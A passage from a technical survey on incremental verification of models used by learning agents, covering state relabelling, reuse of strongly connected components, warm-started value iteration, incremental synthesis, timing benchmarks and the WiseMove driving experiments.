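| L, N | `F b` | kept |

The verifier computes two labels instead of seven. J's label changes, so the verifier recomputes H's. H's label stays the same, because a and b are both still reachable from I. If H had ancestors, the verifier could skip their labels, since the change could affect them only through H. The method of Bianculli and colleagues for edited programs stops early for the same reason.

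The verifier can also use the labels to find counterexamples. Suppose the rule is `F a`. H's label contains a set with `not F a`, so the model violates the rule. That set is in the label only because some successor has a matching set, and I has one. I's set depends on L, where b is true and a never becomes true. The verifier follows these links and returns the path H, I, L, L, and so on forever, without searching the graph again.

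For a model K, McClurg and colleagues give these bounds on the running time, where |φ| is the size of the formula:

| Check | Bound |
|---|---|
| Full check | O(\|K\| × 2^\|φ\|) |
| Recheck | O(\|ancestors(U)\| × 2^\|φ\|) |

The saving thus depends on where the change happens. If the agent makes ten choices in a row with two options each, the tree has 2,047 states. When the transitions of one state just above the leaves change, the verifier relabels that state and its nine ancestors. When all 512 states at that level change, it relabels 1,023 states, half the tree. The factor 2^|φ| is the same in both bounds, so rechecking does not reduce the extra work a long formula requires. To stay within the bound for rechecking, the verifier has to relabel each state after all of its affected successors. Otherwise it may relabel a state several times.

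### Why cycles are a problem

The proof assumes that the model has no cycles except self-loops on final states. This is a minor restriction for networks, since a network that sends packets in circles is faulty anyway, but it excludes most control models. A patrol robot's model has a cycle because the robot returns to its base, and the model of a car that can either stand still or pull away has a self-loop on a state that is not final.

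In a cycle, each label depends on itself, so the verifier has no state to start from. The conditions for "until" also become too weak. For example, suppose a car is inside the stop region and has not stopped in states A and B, and each state leads only to the other. The formula `in_stop_region U has_stopped` can appear in A's label because it appears in B's, and in B's because it appears in A's. Both labels satisfy the conditions, although the car never stops. A general LTL model checker therefore needs an additional test that the awaited event occurs. In a model without cycles, the final states make this test unnecessary.

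Even with that test, the bound for a recheck would be the same as for a full check in many control models. In a strongly connected model, every state can reach every other, so every state is an ancestor of any change. For example, if a robot can get from any room in a building to any other, one blocked corridor puts the whole building into ancestors(U). The verifier might still stop early in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

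A designer can remove the cycles by adding the time to the state, so that every transition leads forward in time. A model with 1,000 states and a horizon of 50 steps becomes a model with 51,000 states, each pairing an original state with a time from 0 to 50. The results cover only those 50 steps. The saving may be small, since a change to one original state affects up to 50 copies of it, and the late copies can have many ancestors. Relabelling therefore suits a planner's tree of simulated futures, which already has no cycles, better than a model of a whole building or road network.

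### Reuse by strongly connected component

Any finite graph divides into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. These components form a graph without cycles, so a change inside one component can affect the labels in that component and in those that lead to it, but not in those it leads to. This would reduce rechecking for a model of several districts joined by one-way roads, but not for a model that consists of a single component.

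Components also matter for finding LTL violations. In the product of the model and the automaton for the negated rule, a violation is a reachable loop through an accepting state, and every loop lies inside one component. Molnár, Darvas and colleagues, in *Saturation-Based Incremental LTL Model Checking with Inductive Proofs*, use this to search for violations while the model checker is still discovering the state space. If the part discovered so far contains no reachable loop through an accepting state, any such loop in the enlarged graph must use at least one new transition.

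1. Collect the states where the new transitions start (the sources) and the states where they end (the targets).
2. Drop every source that no remaining target can reach.
3. Drop every target to which no remaining source has a new transition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets stay the same.

If the sets of sources and targets are empty after pruning, no loop uses a new transition. Otherwise, every remaining source is reachable from some remaining target and every remaining target from some remaining source, so following these paths backwards must eventually close a loop. For LTL, the algorithm treats the accepting states as a third set and prunes it in the same way. An even faster test often makes the search unnecessary, because a new loop can exist only if the exploration has returned to a state it had already found.

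Molnár and colleagues study a state space that grows during a single check rather than edits to a finished model, but their observation also applies to edits that only add transitions. Deleting transitions can't create a loop, so a rule that held on all paths still holds, as long as every state keeps at least one transition. If the rule was violated, however, a deletion may break the loop in the old counterexample, and the verifier must then look for another counterexample.

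In an MDP, the corresponding structure is the end component, a strongly connected set of states that the controller can choose to stay in forever, whatever the random outcomes. Model checkers use end components to find the states from which a controller can satisfy a rule with probability 1. Chatterjee and Łącki (2013), in *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth*, study how to update the division into maximal end components as the controller gains or loses choices. A shield changes the model in this way by removing some of the agent's choices.

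For an MDP with n states, they report that the best earlier methods take O(n) time per change, averaged over a sequence of changes. Their method takes O(k log n) time per deletion on average, where k is the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph with all n states connected to one another has treewidth n − 1. The method is therefore much faster for sparse, tree-like models but no faster for dense ones. It does not cover insertions.

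Questions such as whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1 depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on their exact probabilities. An agent that estimates its model from data changes some probability after almost every observation, but the verifier can keep its answer when an estimate moves from 0.31 to 0.32. It needs to recheck when the agent sees an outcome for the first time. That outcome adds a random transition to the model, which Chatterjee and Łącki's updates do not cover because they apply only to the controller's own choices.

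### Adding states while planning a motion

*Sampling-based Motion Planning with Deterministic µ-Calculus Specifications* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2009) builds incremental checking into a motion planner. The planner samples random positions and connects each one to a graph of earlier positions by computing control inputs that steer the robot between them. Unlike earlier planners of this type, which build trees, it also creates cycles, because a task such as "keep visiting two regions in turn" needs a path that repeats. After each sample, it checks whether the graph now contains a path that carries out the task.

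The tasks are formulas of the µ-calculus, a logic that defines sets of states as solutions of equations. The part of it used here can express everything LTL can, and more. Writing ◇x for "some next state is in x", two basic formulas are:

- `µx.(p or ◇x)`, the smallest set x that contains every state where p holds and every state with a successor in x. These are the states from which some path reaches p.
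- `νx.(q and ◇x)`, the largest set x in which q holds and every state has a successor in x. These are the states from which some path can keep q true forever.

A model checker computes a smallest set by starting with the empty set and adding states until nothing changes, and a largest set by starting with all states and removing those that fail the condition.

Karaman and Frazzoli prove that if a state satisfies a formula in one graph, it still does after the planner adds states and transitions, because the existing paths remain. The planner can therefore keep every positive result. The theorem fails for the full µ-calculus, which can also express the condition "every next state is in x", because a new transition may break that condition. It also doesn't help a verifier that must show that all paths obey a rule, since each added transition may create a path that breaks it.

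To check incrementally, the algorithm keeps a second graph whose nodes are pairs of a state and a subformula, and records which nodes can reach which others. When the planner adds a transition, the algorithm updates this record instead of re-evaluating the formula. Karaman and Frazzoli note that maintaining such a record is easy if edges are only added. If edges can also be removed, the computation needed cannot be bounded in terms of the size of the change alone.

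A small example shows why deletions are harder. Suppose two states on a roundabout lead to each other, and one also has an exit to the goal. Both belong to the set of states that can reach the goal. If the exit closes and the model checker starts from the old set, each state stays in it because the other is still there, although neither can reach the goal any more. Starting from the empty set gives the right answer.

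Karaman and Frazzoli also prove that the probability that their planner finds a solution approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. They assume that a solution exists that leaves some spare control authority and doesn't depend on hitting a region's exact boundary. The theorem doesn't bound the number of samples needed, so if the planner hasn't found a solution, the graph may just be too sparse. Their dynamics also contain no randomness, so the robot follows the planned path exactly, which a car on a wet road may not do.

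### Reusing probabilities in a Markov chain

An MDP under a fixed policy is a Markov chain, a model in which each state has only a probability for each next state. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, reuse results for such chains by computing them in a suitable order. They build on state elimination, which removes states one at a time and adds the probability of passing through the removed state to the direct transitions around it. When the algorithm eliminates state e, the new probability of moving from s₁ to s₂ is

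P(s₁, s₂) + P(s₁, e) × 1/(1 − P(e, e)) × P(e, s₂)

The fraction accounts for the chance that the chain stays in e for a while before leaving. For example, suppose a car moves from an approach lane to a junction with probability 0.4. At each step in the junction, it stays there with probability 0.5, gets across with probability 0.3 and crashes with probability 0.2. Eliminating the junction gives the approach lane a direct probability of 0.4 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.24 of getting across and 0.4 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.16 of crashing. Once only the initial and target states are left, the probability of the transition between them is the probability of ever reaching the target.

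The order of elimination does not affect the result, so Gainer and colleagues leave the "volatile" states, where changes may occur, until last. In the example, roadworks might change where the car goes in the other 60% of cases. If the approach lane and the states affected by the roadworks are volatile, the values 0.24 and 0.16 remain valid, and only the last eliminations need repeating. The proof is that if the states eliminated early have the same neighbourhoods and relative order in both models, their eliminations are the same calculations.

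In one of their examples, a device joining a network chooses an address and tests n times whether another device already uses it. Each additional test adds one state to the chain. With reuse, each increase of n takes a constant amount of work, whereas elimination from scratch takes work proportional to n.

The method suits chains, rings and trees because changes stay local. It loses much of its advantage in dense graphs, where one change can affect most of the eliminations. The designer also needs to know in advance which states may change. This is realistic for a policy with a separate entry for each state, if training now adjusts only some of them. It is less realistic for a neural network, where nearly every state could change.

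An MDP, unlike a chain, leaves choices open, so many verifiers must also find the best or worst action. Gainer and colleagues describe two earlier incremental methods for this case. When the probabilities change but the possible transitions do not, Kwiatkowska and colleagues reuse the computations that depend only on the graph. Forejt and colleagues (2012) use the best policy for the old model to start policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. An optimal policy for a small model is likely to be good in the part that a larger model shares with it, so fewer improvements are needed. A bad starting policy slows the algorithm, but it still finds the right answer, provided it evaluates each policy afresh in the new model.

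### Starting value iteration from old values

Value iteration keeps a number x(s) for each state and improves all the numbers in repeated passes. To find the highest probability with which a controller can reach its goal, each pass applies

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and x is fixed at 1 for the goal and 0 for a crash. After a small change to the model, the old values seem an obvious place to start, since most of them should be nearly right.

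With discounted rewards, value iteration on a changed model converges to the correct values from any starting values, including those computed for the old model. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, which is below 1. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.1 takes at most 688 passes. If the old values are within 1 of the new ones, starting from them takes at most 230.

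Old values can give a wrong answer for the probability of reaching a goal, which has no discount factor. Suppose a car at a junction can wait, which changes nothing, or go, which gets it across with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash. The equation for the junction is x = max(x, 0.9). Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it, and the correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.9. New data then show that going succeeds with probability only 0.6.

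| Pass | Starting from 0 | Starting from the old value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the iteration starts from the old value, it stops at once and returns 0.9, although the car can achieve at most 0.6. This error is dangerous because it overstates how well the car can do. It occurs because the option to wait carries the old value from one pass to the next, just as the two states on the roundabout kept each other in the set.

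The verifier can safely start from the old values here if none of them exceeds the correct new value for its state. Passes that start from zero approach the answer from below. Passes that start between zero and the answer stay between the from-zero values and the answer, so they approach it too. If the change only adds actions, no correct value falls, and the verifier can reuse all the old values. If some values may have fallen, it can reset the ancestors of the changed states to zero and keep the rest. In a strongly connected model, this resets every value, because every state can reach the changed ones.

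The verifier can also merge each maximal end component into a single state and drop the actions that stay inside it. In the example this removes the option to wait, so the equation becomes x = 0.6 and every starting value leads to the right answer. However, the verifier must then keep the end components up to date, which is the problem Chatterjee and Łącki study.

The highest probability of staying safe forever is the largest solution of the equations, so the iteration normally starts from 1. Here, old values that are too low can get stuck, and the verifier then reports a lower probability than the controller could achieve.

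### Changing the goal

Sometimes the model stays the same and the agent receives a new goal. Suppose a delivery robot has the goal `F (at_A and F at_B)`, "visit A and later B". It has already been to A when someone asks it to visit C as well. If the robot planned for both goals from scratch, it would go back to A unnecessarily.

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) defines how a robot should change its strategy when it is given a new goal while already acting. Synthesis means computing a strategy that achieves a goal whatever the environment does. After a history h, the new strategy must satisfy the original goal on the whole trace, including h, and the new goal on the part of the trace that begins at the current moment. The paper's synthesis algorithm has four steps.

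1. Translate each goal into a deterministic automaton that accepts the finite traces that satisfy it.
2. Run the original goal's automaton through h and make the state it reaches the new initial state.
3. Form the product of this automaton and the one for the new goal.
4. Treat the product as a game between the agent and the environment, and work backwards from the accepting states to find every state from which the agent can force a win.

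De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if the initial state is among the winning states, the algorithm returns a strategy that guarantees both goals, and that otherwise no such strategy exists. The algorithm detects a conflict between goals but doesn't determine which goal to give up.

The agent reuses earlier work in the first two steps. It stores the automata of its earlier goals and advances each by one transition per time step, as in ordinary stepwise checking. When a new goal arrives, the agent translates only that goal. Translation usually takes the most computation of any part of synthesis, but the agent must still build and solve the game for all goals together.

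The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goals, which means that an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time and no algorithm can do fundamentally better on all inputs. Ordinary LTLf synthesis has the same complexity, so reuse does not improve the worst case. De Giacomo and colleagues note, however, that the doubly exponential growth is rare in practice. The running time grows only polynomially with the length of the history.

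An alternative is to rewrite the original goal by formula progression and then solve an ordinary synthesis problem for the rewritten goal and the new one. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this doesn't take triply exponential time, even though progression can make a formula exponentially longer. The automaton for the rewritten formula is the original automaton with a different initial state, so its minimal version can't be larger than the original. But a program that translates the long formula from scratch repeats work that reusing the stored automaton would avoid, and this approach was slower in their experiments.

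In incremental synthesis, the old goal remains in force. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) instead considers a running controller whose specification is replaced by a new one. The new controller must fulfil any obligations that the old one left open, but the old rules create no further obligations after the switch. If the switch happens while a car is in the stop region and has not yet stopped, the new controller must still stop the car there, but the old rule no longer applies at the next stop sign. An old rule against collisions also stops applying after the switch, so an engineer who wants to keep it has to include it in the new specification. Finding such a controller is again 2EXPTIME-complete, while checking a given one is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

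## Timing measurements of incremental against full checking

A recheck can be correct but slow, because the verifier needs time to store old results, look them up and work out which still hold. Researchers have timed rechecks of computer networks, communication protocols and simulated traffic. The rechecks ranged from several thousand times faster than a full check to slightly slower, and much of that variation comes from which full check they were compared with.

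### Network updates

The largest of these speed-ups come from the relabelling method of McClurg and colleagues, who timed their search for a safe order of switch changes with four model checkers. The first relabels only the states that a change can affect, and the second relabels the whole graph every time. The third, NuSMV, is a general model checker that starts from scratch for each check. The fourth, NetPlumber, is an incremental checker built for networks.

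The tests used 261 real wide-area networks and two families of artificial ones, FatTree (a data-centre layout) and Small-World. The table gives the average factor by which incremental relabelling shortened the search.

| Compared with | Real networks | FatTree | Small-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full relabelling | 4.26 | 5.27 | 11.74 |
| NuSMV | 447 | 465 | 4,485 |
| NetPlumber | 6.41 | 4.90 | 17.19 |

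Only the first row isolates the effect of reuse, because its two checkers differ only in how much they relabel. NuSMV also handles models with cycles, which the relabelling method excludes. Full relabelling appears to have been about a hundred times faster than NuSMV on the real networks (447 / 4.26 ≈ 105). Most of the 447-fold speed-up therefore came from using a specialised checker, and reuse contributed a factor of about four.

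The NetPlumber comparison has a similar problem, because NetPlumber returns no counterexamples and so the search cannot learn from failed configurations. When McClurg and colleagues gave both checkers the same questions on the Small-World networks, the incremental checker's speedup over NetPlumber fell from a factor of 17.19 to 2.74.

On the real networks, the slowest search took 0.36 seconds with incremental relabelling and 6.71 seconds with full relabelling. The slowest searches took 2.80 and 39.75 seconds on FatTree, and 0.92 and 12.50 seconds on Small-World. Full relabelling therefore took 14 to 19 times as long in the slowest cases. These ratios are higher than the averages, so reuse may save more on harder problems, although the two checkers may have been slowest on different networks. The times also cover the whole search, including work that faster checking cannot shorten, so the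 saving on the checks alone is probably larger.

The averages leave out runs that exceeded ten minutes or ran out of memory, which were less than 8% of the total. The incremental checker failed only where others failed too, so this omission probably doesn't favour it.

McClurg and colleagues also tried Small-World networks of up to 1,500 switches, of which up to 1,015 changed. The longest search took 129 seconds for the slowest of three kinds of rule and 0.85 seconds for the fastest. They timed only the incremental version at this size, so the test shows that the method can handle large networks but not how much of its speed comes from reuse.

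### Changed probabilities in an MDP

Probabilistic models are closer to a learning agent's situation. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, in *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, divide an MDP into strongly connected components and recompute only those that a change can affect. They tested 20 models of communication protocols, with 9,062 to 2.29 million states. In each model, they picked three states at random and shifted probability between the existing outcomes of one choice in each state. Some of their results follow.

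| Model | States | Full check | Recheck | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a network address | 2,288,771 | 191 s | 24.2 s | 7.9 |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 16.4 s | 0.9 s | 18 |
| Consensus, K = 12 | 24,678 | 5.3 s | 0.03 s | about 180 |
| Consensus, K = 16 | 32,486 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s | none |
| Consensus, K = 20 | 40,294 | 19.4 s | 14.2 s | 1.4 |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues say in summary that the rechecks were always faster, by up to 50 times, but their table includes one that was slightly slower and another that was well over 100 times faster.

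The three consensus models describe the same protocol with two processes and differ only in the parameter K. Each had the same number of changed states, so the most likely explanation for the difference is where the random states lay. A change near the target can affect almost every component that leads there, while a change near the start affects few. Three random states per model are too few to establish a typical saving.

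The speedup here also depends on which full check is the baseline. On the largest model, ordinary value iteration took 1,768 seconds, 73 times as long as the recheck. The component-based method without any reuse took about 218 seconds, including the time to find the components, which was already about eight times faster than ordinary value iteration.

The times in the table leave out the search for components, which the verifier may have to repeat when a learning agent sees a new outcome. For the wireless network this search takes 10.2 seconds. Adding it to both times reduces the speed-up from 18 to 2.4.

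Extra processor cores can also narrow the gap. With four threads, the full check of the largest model fell from 191 to 78.4 seconds, but the recheck rose from 24.2 to 28.4 seconds. A recheck often involves too few components to keep several threads busy, and coordinating them still takes time. In one consensus model with about 729,000 states, the recheck took 0.2 seconds on one thread and 14.7 seconds on four.

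The method can save more time by tolerating small errors. If a component's transitions have not changed and the values it depends on have changed by less than ε, the verifier can keep the component's old values with an error below ε. This bound covers a single change, so errors could add up over thousands of small updates unless the verifier always measures the change from the values used in the component's last full calculation.

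### Changed structure

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, allow changes that add or remove states. They time two stages separately. The first builds the MDP from a written description, and the incremental version revisits only the states the change can affect. The second finds the best policy by policy iteration, and the incremental version starts from the old policy. Each row of their table gives the total time for a series of models in which one parameter varies.

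| Series | Build, full | Build, incremental | Policy, full | Policy, incremental | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mer`, 400–500 | 4,375.7 s | 358.3 s | 695.9 s | 683.3 s | 4.9 |
| Network address, 10–20 tests | 853.9 s | 313.7 s | 9,333.9 s | 4,218.4 s | 2.2 |
| Network address, 1–5 tests | 16.2 s | 11.6 s | 49.7 s | 50.9 s | 1.05 |
| `firewire`, 3000–3050 | 265.7 s | 42.4 s | 174 s | 181.6 s | 2.0 |

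Reuse sped up the building stage in all 13 series, by a factor of up to 12. It sped up policy iteration by a factor of 2.2 at most, and slowed it down in two series. Adapting the old policy brings no benefit if that policy needs as many improvements as an arbitrary one.

The overall saving also depends on which stage takes longer. In the `mer` series, model building became 12 times faster, but the whole process became only about five times faster because policy iteration hardly changed. In the second row, if the series covers every value from 10 to 20, the incremental version still takes almost seven minutes per model. That is useful for an engineer comparing designs overnight, but much too slow for a vehicle that must act on the result immediately.

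Gainer and colleagues evaluated their method for Markov chains by counting arithmetic operations instead of measuring time. As they raised the number of tests in the network-address example from 1 to 200, the running total of operations grew quadratically with full checks but linearly when they reused earlier computations. The savings were smaller for a model of five devices that synchronise their clocks, where each step changed more of the transitions. The savings also fell as the researchers divided the clock cycle more finely, which made the graph denser.

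Operation counts don't depend on the computer, so they are easier to compare than seconds, but they leave out the time spent storing and finding old results. They also count all operations equally, although the method can use formulas in place of fixed probabilities, and an operation on a long formula takes longer than one on a number. The counts come from a prototype, so they indicate how the work grows, not how long a finished tool would take.

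### Slightly altered traffic scenarios

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran a test with simulated cars in *Verse*, a Python library that checks safety rules such as "the cars always stay at least one metre apart". For each car, Verse computes a region that contains every position the car could reach, splitting the calculation into branches wherever a car might change lanes. It stores the results in two caches, one for lane-change decisions and one for the motion that follows.

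The test scenario has eight cars on a five-lane road. Three change lanes to avoid collisions, and the others keep their lane and speed. Li and colleagues checked the scenario once, then checked it again, either unchanged or with one small alteration.

| Second scenario | Full check | Recheck | Successful cache look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 450.89 s | 55.34 s | 76.79% |
| One car changes lanes at a gap of 4.5 m instead of 5 m | 421.65 s | 230.12 s | 73.44% |
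| One car starts 10.5 m further along | 365.91 s | 349.68 s | 73.21% |

The saving ranges from 88% for the unchanged scenario to 4% for the new starting position, although the share of successful look-ups (the hit rate) is almost the same. This is probably because the hit rate gives equal weight to a look-up that replaces a quick test and one that replaces a long calculation of the car's motion. A designer who tracks only the hit rate could therefore believe that reuse works well when it saves almost nothing. Ordinary simulations of the same scenario, which follow single trajectories instead of regions, showed the same order, with savings of 91%, 48% and 9%.

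Reusing cached results can also make the check less precise. If the verifier has stored the motion of a larger region that contains the one it needs, it uses the stored result. Li and colleagues prove that this result still covers every reachable position, so reusing it cannot make the verifier miss a collision. But it may cover more positions than a fresh calculation would, and the verifier may then report a collision that cannot happen.

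### When reuse pays

Suppose a full check takes F seconds, a change affects a fraction f of that work, and finding and updating the stored results takes o seconds. A recheck then takes about

fF + o

seconds, and it saves time only if o is less than (1 − f)F. For a full check of 10 seconds, a change that affects 30% of the work and an overhead of 1 second, the recheck takes 4 seconds. If preparing the stored results takes another 30 seconds at the start, reuse breaks even after five changes.

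The fraction f depends on the number of changed states and their position. In the K = 16 consensus model, f was presumably close to 1, so even a small overhead cancelled the saving.

A high average speed-up can include rechecks that are no faster than a full check. Suppose two changes each require a full check of 10 seconds, and rechecks take 0.1 seconds for one and 10 seconds for the other. The speed-ups are 100 and 1, and their geometric mean, the kind of average McClurg and colleagues report for NuSMV, is 10. Total time is the better measure for a long training run, and here it falls only from 20 to 10.1 seconds, a factor of about two.

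Incremental checking used little extra memory in these experiments. Li and colleagues' caches took up less than 5 MB in a program that used about 500 MB, and Forejt and colleagues call their memory overhead negligible. But both tests involved short series of models. If each of a million policy updates added 1 MB of new results to a cache, the total would reach a terabyte, so a verifier that runs throughout training must also delete old results. With relabelling, the label of each state can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

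Applications also differ in how often they repeat checks and how soon they need the answer. *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues, describes two uses. An engineer may check many versions of a design to see how a parameter affects it, or running software may repeatedly check a model of itself and adapt to the result. The engineer benefits from any reduction in total time, but the software needs each answer promptly.

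### Timing inside a learning loop

In these tests, a researcher changed each model by altering a parameter, a few probabilities or one car. If the policy is a neural network, f may be close to 1 at every update. The altered lane-change rule in Verse is the closest of these tests to a policy update, but it changes only one threshold in a hand-written controller, so its 45% saving is weak evidence about neural networks.

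For stepwise checks, the time a faster verifier saves also depends on its share of the whole training loop. Lee and colleagues say the efficiency of the WiseMove verifier is important, but their instructions for repeating the experiments give running times only for whole programs. Training the policy that chooses between manoeuvres takes about 50 minutes for 200,000 steps, or 15 milliseconds per step, on a desktop computer with a 2017 graphics card. This includes the simulator, the neural networks and the verifier. If the verifier took 10% of that time, even an instantaneous check would shorten the run by only five minutes.

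Planning takes much longer. With the default settings, the planner runs 50 simulated searches to a depth of five for each decision, and a short test of 20 episodes takes about 20 minutes. The full experiment takes about 16 hours. A faster verifier could save hours if verification accounts for a large part of that time, but finding out would require timing the verifier and the simulator separately.

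An agent that waits for a recheck before each action faces a stricter limit, which is 0.1 seconds at ten decisions a second. Only three of the 20 single-threaded rechecks by Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu took 0.1 seconds or less. The recheck of the K = 16 consensus model took 11.2 seconds, enough time for 112 decisions. A designer could instead run the recheck in the background and keep the last verified policy in use until the new one passes. That removes the deadline for each action, but a change in the road or the brakes can make the old policy unsafe while the verifier is still running.

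## Simulated trials in which the check sets the reward

A verdict can influence what an agent learns only if the training program turns it into a signal the agent responds to, usually reward. The agent gains reward when it satisfies a rule and loses reward when it breaks one. It can still break the rule, whereas a shield would block unsafe actions.

### The predecessor of WiseMove

Paxton, Raman and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Neural Networks and Tree Search for Task and Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to cross an all-way stop where two one-way roads meet. They divided driving into eight manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead, waiting its turn and changing lanes. Each manoeuvre has a small neural network that sets the acceleration and steering, and another network chooses the manoeuvre. Before the car acts, a planner uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate many sequences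 of manoeuvres, mostly those that look best so far. It runs 100 simulations per decision, looking up to ten seconds ahead.

The rules, including the stop-sign rule, apply in both training and planning. In training, the car gains 200 points for reaching a goal, such as stopping at the sign, and loses 200 for breaking a rule. In planning, a simulated future ends with a penalty as soon as it breaks a rule.

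The penalty for breaking a rule has to be large because the car also loses a few points at every step, for example for harsh steering or for straying from the centre of the lane. Suppose it loses 3 points per step and γ = 0.99. A car that hasn't yet learned to reach the goal then loses about 260 points over 200 steps, so it does better by breaking a rule at once and losing 200.

Paxton and colleagues tested each controller in 100 random traffic situations, with and without a stopped car blocking the lane.

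| Controller | Failures, no stopped car | Failures, stopped car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written driving policy | 0 | 19 |
| One network with 32 neurons, no search | 4 | 45 |
| One network with 256 neurons, no search | 6 | 33 |
| Search over learned manoeuvres, hand-written choice | 4 | 11 |
| Search over learned manoeuvres, learned choice | 0 | 3 |

In all three failures of the full system, the car was boxed in by a stopped car ahead and another alongside. The perfect score in the easier test is weaker evidence, since the hand-written policy matched it and a failure rate of a few per cent can easily go undetected in 100 tests.

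The table gives little evidence about the value of the logic. No controller broke a rule in more than six of 100 situations, and most failures were collisions. All the learned manoeuvres were trained with the rules, so there is no comparison with manoeuvres trained without them.

### How WiseMove uses the verifier

Lee and colleagues at the University of Waterloo built WiseMove partly because Paxton and colleagues had published no software that others could use to check their results. They kept the intersection, the stop-sign rule, the other cars' aggressive driving and the combination of learned manoeuvres with tree search. When they followed only the published description, training often failed to converge and they had to pick good policies from several attempts, so they added further LTL rules to guide the training.

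Once the networks for WiseMove's five manoeuvres are trained, another network learns to choose between them. Tree search can improve its choices while the car is driving.

The stepwise verifier enables a manoeuvre only if its precondition holds, ends an episode when the car breaks a rule, and gives the verdict that determines the final reward. For example, a precondition for following is `G(veh_ahead)`, "there is always a vehicle ahead". No finite trace can establish an "always" formula, so in practice the precondition must mean that the trace has not violated the formula yet. The same formula can then be used to end the manoeuvre when there is no longer a vehicle ahead.

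A manoeuvre also ends on success, after a collision or when its time runs out. Lee and colleagues set a limit of one second per manoeuvre when they trained the network that chooses, and 20 seconds for the whole episode. The agent maximises

−(c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹c_{T−1}) + γᵀz

where cₜ is the cost at step t, which grows with errors in speed and lane position, T is the final step and z is the final reward. The value of z is large and positive for reaching the goal, and large and negative for a collision or a broken rule.

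### What the added rules changed

Lee and colleagues trained each manoeuvre for 100,000 steps, with and without the additional rules. They repeated the training ten times and tested each trained agent in 100 episodes. The table gives the mean success rate, with the standard deviation across the ten repetitions in brackets.

| Manoeuvre | Without added rules | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 15.8% (25.7) | 75.2% (37.9) |
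| Stop | 45.7% (30.2) | 94.0% (10.6) |
| Wait | 0.0% (0.0) | 93.8% (6.1) |
| Follow | 58.2% (19.6) | 78.0% (17.9) |
| Change lane | 52.2% (35.7) | 93.7% (15.7) |

The improvements are too large to be due to chance, except perhaps for following, where the evidence is weaker. They show that the rules speed up learning, but the rules may not be necessary. The comparison stops after a tenth of the training that the final manoeuvres received, and the agents without the rules might have caught up with more training.

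The lane-keeping results varied greatly between repetitions. The standard deviation was 37.9 around a mean of 75.2%, so some repetitions must have done very badly, and an engineer who trained this manoeuvre only once could have ended up with a policy that rarely works. This doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' description of their results as robust and repeatable, which they base on the standard deviations.

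The gain in lane keeping comes mainly from `G(not stopped_now)`. Without this rule, the car learns to avoid the collision penalty by standing still. The rule works as a training signal because it is a safety property, although Lee and colleagues label it "liveness". The verifier can therefore end the episode and impose the penalty at the first stationary step, whereas `F at_goal` would never trigger a penalty.

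### What tree search added

The full system was tested in ten trials of 100 episodes, with these average results:

| | Success | Rule violation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tree search | 89.7% | 4.24% | 4.41% |
| With tree search | 98.0% | 0.60% | 1.40% |

The two rows differ in more than the use of tree search. For each trial without tree search, Lee and colleagues retrained the network that chooses manoeuvres. For the trials with tree search, they used a single network that already achieved 92% on its own. It is therefore fairer to compare 92% with 98%, and on that comparison tree search still cuts failures from 8% to 2%.

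Choosing a good network probably explains little of the gain. If every retrained network had a true success rate of 89.7%, success rates measured over 100 episodes would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.0 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.66, so the networks may all have been about equally good. But the result with search comes from only one network, so its small standard deviation of 1.05 reflects differences in traffic and doesn't include variation between training runs.

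Look-ahead also has an advantage in the simulator because the other cars follow a fixed driving policy, and a planner that simulates them with that policy knows what they will do next. Real drivers are less predictable, so the search would probably prevent fewer collisions on a real road. Even in the simulator, a collision rate of 1.4% means about one collision in every 70 crossings. Lee and colleagues say that checking rules during learning typically improves safety but does not guarantee it, because training is finite and the networks only approximate the best policy.

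### Why the learner must see the monitor's state

A reward that depends on history can mislead an agent that observes only the current state. Suppose a car is about to leave the stop region at walking pace. It will earn 200 points if it has stopped and lose 200 if it has not. An agent that observes only position and speed has to learn one value for both cases, the average over its past attempts.

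If the car had stopped in 75% of those attempts, the learned value is

0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 200 = 100

although the true value for a car that has not stopped is −200. Better behaviour makes the error worse. Once the car stops in 95% of attempts, the learned value rises to 180, and running the sign looks even more attractive from this position.

The remedy is to give the agent the monitor's state along with the car's state, as in the product. The agent can then learn that driving on has a value of 200 in q₀ and −200 in q₁.

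In WiseMove, Lee and colleagues do this by hand. They include in the agent's observation whether the car has entered the stop region, whether it has stopped there and how long it has waited. Together with the car's position, these inputs determine whether the monitor is in q₀ or q₁, and the episode ends when the monitor reaches q₂. They are enough for the stop-sign rule, but another rule may need a new flag, and nothing warns a designer who forgets to add it. Paxton and colleagues describe a Rabin automaton as the agent's memory, but the network inputs they list represent its state through similar flags.

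Elapsed time is also part of the history, but WiseMove's observation contains no clock for the 20-second limit. The agent therefore can't tell whether the car has one second left or 19, even though with one second left it has almost no chance of reaching the goal.

### Rewards computed from an automaton

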